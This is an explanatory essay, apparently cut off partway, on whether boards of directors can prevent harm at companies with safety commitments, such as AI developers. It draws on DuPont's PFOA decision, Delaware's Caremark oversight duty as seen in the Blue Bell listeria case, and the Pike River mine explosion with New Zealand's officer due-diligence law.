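# Whether boards of directors can prevent harm in companies with safety commitments

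## What a board can do to prevent harm

A board of directors is legally responsible for a company. It appoints the chief executive, supervises the managers who run the business, and can dismiss them. Because nobody inside the company ranks higher, people who worry about a dangerous product tend to look to the board to stop it. Whether boards can do so now matters a good deal for artificial intelligence developers, several of which have made safety commitments. These are published promises to limit specified harms, for example by not releasing a model until set safeguards are in place. The boards oversee these commitments while the companies compete with one another and raise money. Boards in older industries have had much longer to show what they can do about dangers that their own managers create.

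### How a board works and what it can order

A board is a small, part-time body. In 2025, most boards of listed US companies had eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to Jones's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. Boards of large US companies met eight times a year on average, and most met six to nine times, according to *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report*, an undated summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

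Before each meeting, directors receive a pack of financial results, progress reports and proposals that need a vote. Managers write most of it. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) point out in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring* that even well-meaning chief executives may pass on only highly distilled information, partly out of respect for busy people and partly out of custom. They also mention directors who skim the pack for the first time on the way to the meeting.

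A board's formal powers are very wide. Delaware's company law is the usual reference point because more than half of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the company's founding document provides otherwise. In Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016), Steven Boivie, a management professor at Texas A&M University, lists the board's main powers as hiring and firing the chief executive, setting that person's pay, approving or rejecting major strategic decisions, and advising the top managers. A board that wants to keep a product off the market can therefore order a delay, refuse to fund the product, or replace a chief executive who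 will not comply.

A board also needs ways to find things out. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommend that directors get accurate and timely information, direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and independent outside advice at the company's expense. How far a director can insist on these depends on national law and the company's own rules.

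Two limits on these powers are easy to overlook. First, directors decide by vote, so a lone director can ask questions, object and resign but cannot halt anything. Under Delaware's default rules, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine, and three of those five can carry a decision. Second, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors, with or without a reason, so they may replace a board that defies them for the sake of safety.

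### Boards, committees, advisers and trusts

Board structure varies by country and company. In the United States, executives and outsiders sit on a single board. Germany and some other countries use two boards. A supervisory board, which has no executives and often includes employee representatives, appoints and monitors a management board that runs the company. In the OECD's view, this split strengthens independence from management. It also means that nobody on the supervisory board helps manage the business it oversees, though the employee representatives may well work there.

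Boards hand detailed work to committees. A board safety committee is a group of directors who oversee safety and report to the full board. The Delaware Code allows a board to give a committee all of its authority except the power to change the bylaws and to act on certain matters that need a shareholder vote. A board can also create a committee that only reads reports. Whether a safety committee can stop a release depends on the resolution or bylaw that set it up.

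Unlike directors, members of an advisory board have no vote on the company's decisions. Managers can ignore their advice, even when it is excellent, and the company can disband the advisory board.

Some companies instead change who picks the directors. A Delaware company's founding document can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A trust or foundation that holds those shares can therefore choose directors whom ordinary investors cannot remove at will. The trustees do not run the company, however, so the directors they elect must still learn of a danger and vote to act on it.

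All these arrangements depend on independent directors, who have no job at the company and no material tie to its management. The exact test varies. Many countries also limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent, and some require independence from large shareholders. A director whom the chief executive picked, or who is a chief executive elsewhere, may pass every formal test and still be reluctant to challenge management. Independence from management also doesn't make directors indifferent to profit, since they can own shares and care about little except the share price.

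### Loss to the company and harm to outsiders

Delaware directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the state's own guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. The OECD also expects boards to deal fairly with workers, customers and affected communities, but in the service of the company's long-term success. Many dangers threaten both shareholders and the public. When a product injures its buyers quickly and visibly, sales collapse, so a board that protects shareholders' money also protects the public.

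Profit and preventing harm conflict when the harm is slow, spread thinly over many people and hard to trace. The best-documented example is probably DuPont, the American chemical company. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses the company's internal papers to reconstruct one decision. DuPont made Teflon with a chemical called PFOA at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 its staff knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and they had just found it in the tap water of nearby communities. That May, nine heads of business units met with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, continue but burn off the waste, or change nothing. They changed nothing, and the company later more than doubled production.

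An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all when Shapira and Zingales convert the future costs into 1984 values. They put the cost to human health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts and leaving out all damage to the environment. So for society the incinerator was a bargain. For DuPont the sum looked different. The company eventually agreed to fines, settlements and health monitoring worth a little over $1.1 billion, but most of that fell due decades later, and at the interest rates of 1984 it was worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. A manager who thinks only of shareholders buys the incinerator if

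chance of getting caught × $100 million > $18.8 million,

which is to say if the chance exceeds about 19%. Shapira and Zingales think managers would have put it lower. When the US environmental regulator offered a partial amnesty in 1991, chemical companies filed 11,000 reports of risks they had kept to themselves, four times as many as in the previous 15 years together.

Nobody knows what figure, if any, the managers had in mind, and the 19% leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation. The papers also show real uncertainty about how bad the effects were, rather than a plain decision to hurt people. But whatever the exact numbers, polluting may well have been the better bet for shareholders, and a board that was loyal to them and knew all the facts could have approved it. Concern for the company's reputation would have been a weak deterrent. Shapira and Zingales cite research in which companies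 suffer little loss of reputation for harming third parties, compared with cheating the customers and investors they have contracts with. The legal duty of oversight might not have helped much either, because it concerns violations of law, and the federal chemicals statute of 1976 let companies go on using substances already in use, including PFOA.

One response is to change directors' duties. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its founding document. Its directors could buy the incinerator without having to claim that it would make money. They could also decide, after balancing all three, not to buy it. These directors may protect outsiders at shareholders' expense, but they decide how much protection is enough.

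### Five conditions

Suppose a harm is on its way and the board could in principle stop it. Five things then have to go right:

1. Information: news of the danger reaches the board while there is still time to act.
2. Understanding: the directors grasp what the news means.
3. Power: the board has the authority to do something effective about it.
4. Willingness: enough directors vote to use that authority.
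5. Obedience: managers and staff carry out the decision.

The closest match to this list in the research literature is the "quad model" of Hambrick and colleagues, who argue that a director is likely to monitor managers well only if that same person has independence, expertise in the matter at hand, enough time, and motivation. In their view, spreading these qualities across different directors does not help much, because the independent director may know nothing about the subject and the expert may have no time. Expertise is also specific to a subject, so a retired accountant may understand a balance sheet but not a discussion of toxicology. The model is theoretical, and the paper does not test it. Because it focuses on individual directors and largely assumes that the board has power and that managers obey it, the list above adds those two conditions.

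Many boards may fail first because they lack information. In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie and his co-authors doubt that directors are well placed to monitor managers at all, given how much information a group of people would have to obtain, process and share. DuPont is consistent with this view. The memo summarising the 1984 meeting left out key details about PFOA, and the papers that later came out in court contain no sign that directors or chief executives took an active part. The studies across many companies examine why managers withhold information.

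Directors' willingness to monitor managers deserves more attention than it gets. Researchers who interviewed directors from the boards of more than 140 companies reported in Canadian Accountant that nearly all of them saw their job mainly as supporting managers, and only secondarily, if at all, as monitoring them. Opposing a chief executive can also hurt a director's standing. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large study in which directors who had backed moves against a chief executive at one company found that fellow directors on their other boards stopped asking for their opinion. Even a director who monitors well may not prevent harm to people outside the company. Hambrick and colleagues define a good monitor as one who acts roughly as a large, dispassionate shareholder would, and a director could meet that standard and still vote against DuPont's incinerator.

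An invented example shows how the conditions combine. Say the chance that the news arrives in time is 0.6. If it arrives, the chance that the directors understand it is 0.7; if they understand it, the chance that they have the power to act is 0.8; if they have the power, the chance that they are willing to use it is 0.5; and if they do use it, the chance that managers obey is 0.9. Then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15.

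The board stops about 15% of the harms it could stop, although each of the five conditions has at least an even chance of being met. Raising willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase that figure to about 27%. Perfect obedience would increase it only from 15% to about 17%, because obedience was already high. Reform helps most when it improves the weakest condition. A company that improves a strong one, for example by adding a formal veto for a board that already had the power to act, will prevent very few additional harms. Even a board with 0.9 on all five conditions would miss about four harms in ten.

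Each probability must be conditional on the one before it, because the conditions affect one another. Directors who understand a technology ask better questions and so learn more. A board known for dismissing people may stop receiving bad news. Raising the probability of willingness to 0.9 while holding the others fixed is therefore a simplification, and the gain in a real company could be larger or smaller.

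### Deterrence

A board can also prevent harm before it reviews a plan. Managers who expect the directors to ask about safety may do the tests first, or drop a risky plan before anyone outside their department hears of it. To extend the invented example, suppose managers abandon 30 of 100 harmful plans because they expect awkward questions. If the board then blocks 15% of the remaining 70, or about 11, nearly three quarters of the abandoned or blocked plans will have been dropped before they reached the board.

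Deterrence may therefore be the larger effect, but it is very hard to observe. Hambrick and colleagues argue that good monitoring makes chief executives less likely to propose unsound plans, but they do not measure this. Abandoned plans leave few records, whereas disasters lead to inquiries and lawsuits, so a collection of famous failures will understate how much harm good boards prevent through deterrence. Managers who expect questions can also learn to hide things. An in-house lawyer at DuPont ran workshops teaching employees how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA.

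In any case of harm, identifying which condition failed does not settle whether a different board would have changed the outcome. At DuPont, the condition that failed seems to have been information, since the evidence suggests the directors knew very little. But the company's filing for 1984 shows that every director outside the compensation committee shared in an incentive plan tied to earnings. If someone had shown them the whole file, they would still have had to choose between $18.8 million of the company's money and the health of people who did not yet know their water was contaminated.

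## Blue Bell Creameries: the duty to oversee under Delaware law

DuPont's directors may have known almost nothing about PFOA. Under Delaware law, such ignorance can sometimes make directors personally liable, because they owe their company a duty of oversight. They must try in good faith to set up a reporting system and to respond to warnings that the company is breaking the law. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that established it. For two decades, few directors had much reason to fear it. Then a shareholder in Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, persuaded Delaware's Supreme Court that the company's board might never have tried to find out whether its ice cream was safe.

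### What the managers knew and what the board heard

Blue Bell Creameries was founded in 1907 and makes little besides ice cream. The Kruse family took charge in 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and also chairman in 2014. He and his cousin Greg Bridges were responsible for plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. In an outbreak that came to light in 2015, Blue Bell's products infected eight adults with the bacterium listeria, and three of them died.

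This section relies mainly on the 2019 opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* by Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice. Strine based his account on the complaint of a shareholder, Jack Marchand, and on board minutes Marchand had obtained. At that stage the court had to draw every fair inference in Marchand's favour, so the events described are allegations rather than findings.

In 2009, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into cartons and wafers at the Texas plant. Kruse told them that the company took condensation seriously. They returned ten months later and cited ten violations, including another drip, and a spider and its web near the ingredients. Inspections of the other two plants between 2010 and 2014 found similar problems. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

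| Date | What reached managers | What the board minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory reports likely listeria at the Oklahoma plant on the 20th and again on the 24th | Meeting on the 29th: nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests in Oklahoma; three tests for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state environmental regulator |
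| September 2014 | Positive tests continue through the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 2015 | Texas health officials report positive samples on the 13th; company swabs on the 19th and 21st are positive too | Meeting on the 19th: nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | Blue Bell has begun a limited recall two days earlier | First discussion: the FDA and Texas inspectors are looking into the recall |
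| 25 March 2015 | Health authorities suspect a link to infections in Kansas; a wider recall has begun | A resolution supporting the chief executive, management and employees |

On 20 April 2015 Blue Bell recalled all its products. It closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and nearly ran out of money. An outside fund rescued it in return for, among other things, a director with five of the board's 15 votes.

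Information is the condition that failed most plainly. If managers had been required to send positive test results to the board, the directors would have heard about listeria on 29 January 2014, nearly 13 months before the first recall. It is much less clear whether they would have closed a plant over a laboratory report. When they did find out, they left the response to management, and even after three deaths they quickly gave way to the chief executive. In February 2016 the board voted to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, and the board voted again and gave him both jobs back, with only two directors holding out.

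### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts normally leave directors' decisions alone if the directors made them honestly and on reasonable information, however badly things turned out. The rule is hard to apply to a case like Blue Bell, where nobody on the board decided to sell contaminated ice cream and the directors' fault, if any, was that they didn't know about the contamination.

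William Allen, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, addressed this problem in *In re Caremark* (1996), while reviewing the settlement of a lawsuit against a healthcare company's directors. He wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to ensure that important information will reach it in time. Directors could decide how detailed the reports should be. They would be liable for wrongdoing they didn't know about only if there had been a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system. Allen thought this was about the hardest kind of claim for a shareholder to win in company law.

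In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and set out two ways for directors to breach the duty:

1. They completely fail to put any reporting system or controls in place.
2. They have a system, but consciously fail to monitor it or to act on what it brings them.

Both require bad faith. Directors who honestly try to do their job are not liable, even if they are very careless. The law treats those who knowingly neglect their duty as disloyal. A Delaware company may promise in its founding document not to seek damages from directors for carelessness, but it cannot make that promise for disloyalty, and it cannot reimburse a director who acted in bad faith. Deeken, writing for the law firm Akin, uses Blue Bell to warn directors about liability that neither the company nor an insurer will cover.

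The shareholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees had not complied with the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. But the board had met its duty to oversee by putting real resources into compliance and receiving periodic reports.

The Court of Chancery sided with Blue Bell's directors for much the same reason. The company had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and a laboratory that tested for contamination. Managers reported regularly to the board on operations. The judge thought Marchand was complaining that this system had worked badly, and that this did not amount to a breach of the directors' duty.

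The Supreme Court disagreed because, as Strine explained, the manuals, inspections and laboratory tests gave information to managers, and nothing required managers to pass it on to the board. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time on its agenda for it, and no rule about which reports it should see. Following food regulations "in a nominal way" showed only that managers were going through legally required routines. Managers also discussed operations with the directors, but managers at every company do that at almost every meeting, and if such talk satisfied the duty, no board could ever breach it. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, and a board that made no effort to hear about it could be acting in bad faith.

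The decision let Marchand go on to gather evidence, but it did not make the directors liable. The court's standard is also easier for a board to meet than it may seem, because the court considered whether Blue Bell's directors had tried to set up an oversight system, and expressly not how well one would have worked. A food safety committee that met twice a year and misunderstood every report would probably have protected the directors from this lawsuit, even though it would not have reduced the risk of listeria.

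It may also matter that the case against Blue Bell's board was easy to make. *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, a note in the Boston College Law Review, identifies two features that the court relied on, the company's single product and its close supervision by regulators. Both make it easy to say which risk the board should have monitored. A shareholder in a company with 40 products and few rules would have a harder time showing that the directors had neglected something so central.

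### Ignored warnings and the duty of officers

*In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) came a few months later and is the standard example of the second kind of breach. Clovis was a small drug company whose prospects depended heavily on one lung cancer drug. The rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count a tumour as responding only if a later scan confirmed the response. Shareholders alleged that managers published figures that included unconfirmed responses, which made the drug look more effective than it was, and that the board received reports showing this and let it continue. The Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed.

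Clovis's directors regularly discussed the trial, a kind of board oversight that Blue Bell lacked. If the allegations were right, the directors received the information and either failed to understand it or were unwilling to act on it. *Caremark Compliance for the Next Twenty‐Five Years*, a law journal article, treats the two cases as rare examples of oversight claims that survived a motion to dismiss. It reads them as pushing boards to make sure that oversight works, beyond merely attempting it. That may be too hopeful a description of the law, since Strine firmly declined to judge effectiveness.

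In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Shareholders had accused the former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring sexual harassment there. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, but it includes reporting serious warnings upwards. This could help boards a good deal, because the people who have the bad news are legally obliged to report it. The court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because the board had tried to improve the company's culture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). In September 2025 the same court let oversight claims proceed in a case about Teligent, a drug maker. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) presents the decision as a warning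 to boards and officers.

### Legal risks, harmless risks and who gets the money

The duty applies far more to breaches of law than to dangerous decisions. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of the coming crash. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in *In re Citigroup* (2009). The bank had procedures for monitoring risk, and the judge would not treat a failure to foresee investment losses as a failure to oversee illegal conduct.

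Recent rulings have taken the same approach. In a dismissal summarised by LexBlog, the court said that directors are liable only if they actually knew of evidence of illegality and disregarded it, not if they merely should have known. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* reports that in August 2026 the court dismissed a suit over a panel that blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight, holding that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized".

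A decision that may break the law can still count as an ordinary business risk if the board takes legal advice first. Illumina, a biotechnology company, completed a takeover although the European Commission had ordered it to wait. The Commission fined it about €432 million, but withdrew the fine after the EU's top court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction. In October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), the Delaware court dismissed the claims against the directors, partly because no valid EU law had applied to Illumina and partly because the board had relied on extensive legal advice.

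So the duty protects least against harms that are serious but lawful, such as those from DuPont's PFOA. The same gap matters for AI developers when their safety commitments are promises rather than legal requirements.

People injured by a company cannot sue its directors for breaching the duty of oversight. Directors owe the duty to the company, and shareholders enforce it through a derivative suit on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Even the best-known settlement connected with the outbreak paid investors. It came from a separate lawsuit over losses in a partnership that held an interest in the business. *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M* (Pusey, 2020) reports that Blue Bell cancelled a $45.2 million loan to the partnership and agreed to pay $15 million in cash to investors who had no part in running the company. The families of the dead had to turn to other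 areas of law. Kruse later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine, before he had been held liable for breaching the duty of oversight.

Most oversight suits end before anyone testifies. The board normally decides whether to pursue a claim that belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to sue must first give specific reasons to doubt that the board could decide impartially. To sue the two Blue Bell executives, Marchand needed to cast doubt on directors with eight of the 15 votes. The Court of Chancery found that he had done so for only seven. The eighth vote belonged to W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his career to the Kruses. The family had also led the fundraising for a college building named after him. The lower court considered Rankin independent because he had voted against restoring Kruse as chairman. Strine counted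 Rankin as the eighth vote Marchand needed, reasoning that opposing a friend on a question of governance is much easier than suing him.

The cases that survive tend to settle, and insurers often pay. Bloomberg Law reports that after 2019 the drug distributor Cencora settled a case about suspicious opioid shipments for $111 million, and Meta settled one about its handling of a data scandal for $190 million. FirstEnergy, an American electricity company, agreed to a $180 million settlement over a bribery affair, which directors' insurance paid, according to The D&O Diary's *Derivative Settlements*. Directors occasionally pay with their own money. *Outside Director Liability*, a Stanford Law Review article, describes how 12 outside directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in a fraud, personally contributed $24.75 million to a shareholder settlement in 2005. There was no evidence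 that they had knowingly taken part in the fraud. Their payment alarmed directors, which suggests that such payments were unusual.

Blue Bell did not settle Marchand's case. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) suggests that too little insurance may have been the reason. A special committee of the board investigated and decided to pursue the claims itself, then handed them back to Marchand's estate in 2024. The first trial of an oversight claim began in February 2026, 30 years after *Caremark*, and finished in late March. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors were still likely to win, though their testimony had raised doubts in court about whether Blue Bell had any real system for reporting warnings.

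### Access to board records since 2025

Shareholders who sue directors for failing to oversee a company must state detailed facts before they can demand evidence from the other side, and most of those facts are inside the company. Under Section 220 of Delaware's company law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can ask to inspect certain books and records before suing. Marchand did so, and the gaps in Blue Bell's minutes became his best evidence. If a year's minutes never mention listeria, a judge can infer that the directors never discussed it.

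In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right in a statute known as SB 21. One aim, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026), was to limit vexatious demands for records. Bloomberg Law calls the restriction a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to the departure of some prominent companies for other states. Shareholders can now generally obtain a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes and the materials directors received for their meetings. To obtain anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need for those particular records.

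A future plaintiff like Marchand could still obtain minutes that show no regular discussion of food safety. Proving what managers knew would be harder without their emails, unless a regulator had published that information, as the FDA did for Blue Bell after the recall. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports Kruse's trial testimony that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, that the monthly board meetings produced detailed minutes, and that there was also an "open door". Informal warnings are especially hard to prove because a conversation creates none of the records on the list. This hurts shareholders trying to show that a director was warned, and it may also hurt an honest director who did ask about safety but has no record of it.

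SB 21 has also made it harder to challenge directors' impartiality. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, a shareholder who disagrees must now plead "substantial and particularized facts". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* explains that a court has applied this presumption to derivative suits generally. The shareholder in that case had pointed to directors who served on other boards with the chairman and invested in professional sports teams alongside him, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting SB 21*. Arguments about gratitude and friendship, like those that disqualified Rankin, will probably carry less weight at listed companies.

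In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that the ruling concerned other sections of the statute, chiefly those on transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. The restriction on records therefore remains in force, but the court has not ruled on it directly.

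### Whether the duty changes what companies do

The duty had existed for 13 years when inspectors found the first drips at Blue Bell, but it had not led the board to set up even an annual report on food safety. Any argument that the duty prevents harm must therefore rest mostly on what happened after 2019.

Boards seem to have reacted to the 2019 opinion. A judge handling the case said it had "spawned a million CLE panel discussions" (continuing education for lawyers), according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Bid to Exit Outbreak Claims Baffles Delaware Judge* (2025). Law firms advised clients to form committees, reserve regular time for the most important risks and record these discussions in the minutes. *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk* (2020) is typical, and applies the lesson of Blue Bell to data breaches. The best recent evidence is *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025),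 which examines every Delaware oversight decision since 1996. It concludes that the apparent demand for more compliance has reshaped boardroom practice, but that courts have rarely held anyone liable.

Shiman regards this as a mismatch between the doctrine's reputation and its substance, but the mismatch could be useful. Directors who overestimate their chance of being sued may set up the reporting system that Blue Bell lacked, and that system will bring them bad news even if their fears were unreasonable. The exaggerated fear may not last, though, because directors learn from each well-publicised dismissal how small the risk is. Companies can also reincorporate in another state. A Texas lawyer told Bloomberg Law that the law there presumes directors acted in good faith and requires a shareholder to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law.

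Critics think the duty mostly produces paperwork. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* tells companies that good records are a powerful defence, even when shareholders are only asking for documents. The minutes of a board that follows this advice could look much the same whether the directors discussed safety seriously or were just given 40 more pages of meeting papers that they never discussed.

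*Board Overload* (2026) objects more broadly that, as duties pile up, even capable directors tire, fall back on rules of thumb and stop trying to learn unfamiliar subjects, while the board as a whole neglects strategy and large-scale risks. In terms of the five conditions, more information can reduce understanding. The article proposes that regulators tell companies how to behave but let them decide who does what. It also argues that courts should impose oversight liability only for important matters and interpret shareholders' inspection rights generously, whereas Delaware narrowed those rights in 2025.

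Neither side has shown what happened to the number of people hurt, and studying court decisions cannot answer that question. Researchers could compare recalls or safety violations before and after 2019 at Delaware companies and at similar companies incorporated elsewhere, though any effect would be harder to detect if law firms gave all their clients the same advice. On the current evidence, the duty probably helps most at companies where safety reports don't reach the board, since requiring certain reports to go to directors takes little effort and would have given Blue Bell's board more than a year's notice. It helps much less where directors already receive the reports and prefer not to act.

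It also depends on managers looking for the danger. At the trial, Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's vice president of operations, testified about his time as quality control manager. He said that the company had found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive had stopped further testing and distributed the products for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). If that is right, managers would have had fewer test results to send to the board, even if a rule had required them to send them all. The directors would have needed to hear from Kollman or order the tests themselves.

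## Pike River Coal: a personal safety duty for directors

Blue Bell's board had no safety committee and no regular report on food safety. The board of Pike River Coal, a New Zealand mining company, had a committee for health, safety and the environment, and its monthly meeting papers included a section on safety. On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the company's mine and killed 29 men. New Zealand later made directors and senior managers personally responsible for checking that their companies keep people safe, a much stricter duty than Delaware's duty of oversight.

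### What the directors knew about the gas

Coal gives off methane as miners cut it, and methane explodes when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air. An underground mine needs fans to dilute the gas and carry it out. In September 2010 the company began hydro mining, which cuts coal with a jet of water. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Commission's Report* (2012) describes high methane readings on most days after that, many of them dangerously high. There were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the explosion, according to the broadcaster RNZ (2012). The instruments may well have missed more, because the sensor at the bottom of the ventilation shaft had not worked for 11 weeks and the one near the top could not register above 2.96%. Some workers also bypassed the sensors on their machines because the sensors kept cutting the power.

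Almost none of this reached the directors. Their monthly report mainly gave injury rates and time lost to accidents, and those figures can improve while an explosion becomes more likely. John Dow, who chaired the board, testified that he had not known that workers were bypassing safety devices or that methane had frequently passed 5%, and that he had expected managers to tell the board about such things (Barrett, *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures*).

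The board came closest to testing its managers on gas four days before the explosion, when Douglas White, the mine manager, told the directors that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration than a significant problem". White had been a deputy chief inspector of mines in Australia, while none of the directors seems to have had any experience of underground coal mining, so they were badly placed to argue with him. But they needed no expertise to ask how often methane had passed 5% in the past month. It had done so six times over one five-day period in October.

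The directors paid no closer attention to ventilation. Pike River put its main fan underground, which no gassy coal mine had done before. A ventilation consultant and some of the staff objected, but nobody reviewed the decision, and the board did not assess the fan's location. The fan failed in the explosion.

The safety committee had two members, Dow and a mechanical engineer, and was supposed to meet every six months. By the time of the explosion it had not met for 13 months and had no meetings scheduled for 2011. Dow said this was because the whole board was taking more interest in safety. The committee had recommended outside audits of the safety systems, but gave way when senior managers wanted to postpone them.

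Dow could have had better information by asking for it. In July 2010 the company received a risk survey done for its insurers, which rated a methane explosion as "possible" and recommended a full assessment of the mine's risks. Dow knew about the survey but did not read it, and neither the board nor the committee saw it. A year earlier, after a colleague told him of worries about the mine, he had spoken to a mining consultant, David Stewart. Stewart visited the mine eight times in early 2010 and found serious problems with safety-critical systems. Dow asked him afterwards how the visits had gone, but never asked for his reports. Dow told the commission that managers with concerns could have approached him at company dinners or barbecues, for example.

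### Production pressure and what a competent board would have done

The company badly needed to sell coal. It had planned to produce more than a million tonnes a year by 2008, but it didn't sell its first coal, 42,000 tonnes, until 2010. That year it raised NZ$140 million from shareholders and borrowed another NZ$66 million from its largest shareholder. On the day of the explosion it was trying to raise NZ$70 million more.

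This pressure affected how the company mined. The company originally planned to build a second air intake, which would also have given the men a way to walk out, and to start hydro mining near it. Instead, it started close to the bottom of the existing shaft to bring in cash sooner. The board approved a bonus for workers if they met a production target by a set date, and the bonus shrank with each week they were late, according to the NZ Herald.

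The commission expected a competent board to have a list of the company's most serious risks and to order regular independent audits. Such a board would also have wanted proof that gas monitoring and ventilation worked, and an account of what managers had done after each near miss. Dow saw most of this as the managers' business, and compared the separation of governance and management to that of church and state. The commission rejected the comparison because managers get their authority from the board. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the commission's conclusion that "Mining should have stopped until the risks could be properly managed".

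Inquiries have the benefit of hindsight, and the directors had some reason to trust their managers, who had taken advice from 36 consultants. But the insurers' survey was available about four months before the explosion, so the board could have received the information in time. It is less clear what the directors would have done with it. They could have stopped mining, but that would have cut off revenue while they were asking investors for more money, so even a board that had read every report might have settled for a promise to fix the ventilation later.

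### The due diligence duty

When the Pike River mine exploded, New Zealand could prosecute directors over a company's safety offence only if they had "directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in, or participated in" it. A director who knew nothing about the offence was therefore fairly safe from prosecution. In *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, High Court judge Gault (2026) traces the present law to Pike River. The royal commission found the old rule inadequate, and a government taskforce recommended copying Australia, where directors must take active steps.

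The New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* did this in section 44. It applies to officers, meaning directors and anyone else with significant influence over how the business is managed, such as a chief executive. Each officer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its own safety duties. In the original version, that includes taking reasonable steps to:

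1. learn about health and safety at work, and keep that knowledge up to date;
2. understand what the business does and the hazards that come with it;
3. ensure that the company has, and uses, suitable resources and processes to control those hazards;
4. ensure that it has a process for receiving information about incidents and risks, and for responding in good time;
5. ensure that it has, and uses, processes for complying with the Act;
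6. verify that all these resources and processes exist and are in use.

At Pike River, the second step would have required directors from other industries to learn how methane builds up in a coal mine and how it is controlled. The fourth would have made them ask why a monthly safety report never mentioned explosive gas. The sixth matters most because it would have made reading the insurers' survey and Stewart's reports part of Dow's job. Delaware has no real equivalent, and Pike River's board could have defended itself there by pointing to its committee and its monthly report.

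| | Delaware's duty of oversight | New Zealand's section 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests it serves | The company and its shareholders | Workers, and other people whom the work puts at risk |
| Standard | Good faith: an honest but careless director is not liable | The care, diligence and skill of a reasonable officer in the same circumstances |
| Who enforces it | Shareholders, through a derivative suit | Mainly safety regulators, through criminal prosecution |

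New Zealand's duty also narrows the gap that Delaware law leaves for serious but lawful dangers. A company must do whatever is reasonably practicable to keep people safe, so failing to reduce a serious danger when it reasonably could have is likely to be a breach. The duty covers only harm from work, however. Lawmakers did not write the Act to deal with public health in general, and it would be hard to apply to slow pollution like DuPont's.

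### Prosecutions

The courts first had to decide what the duty covers. In 2020 the High Court ruled on the prosecution of a helicopter pilot after a fatal crash. According to Hesketh Henry's *The High Court clarifies the liability of 'officers'* (2021), the ruling means that due diligence can extend beyond governance, depending on the business and the officer's role in it. In a small company, a director may also do operational work, such as flying the helicopter.

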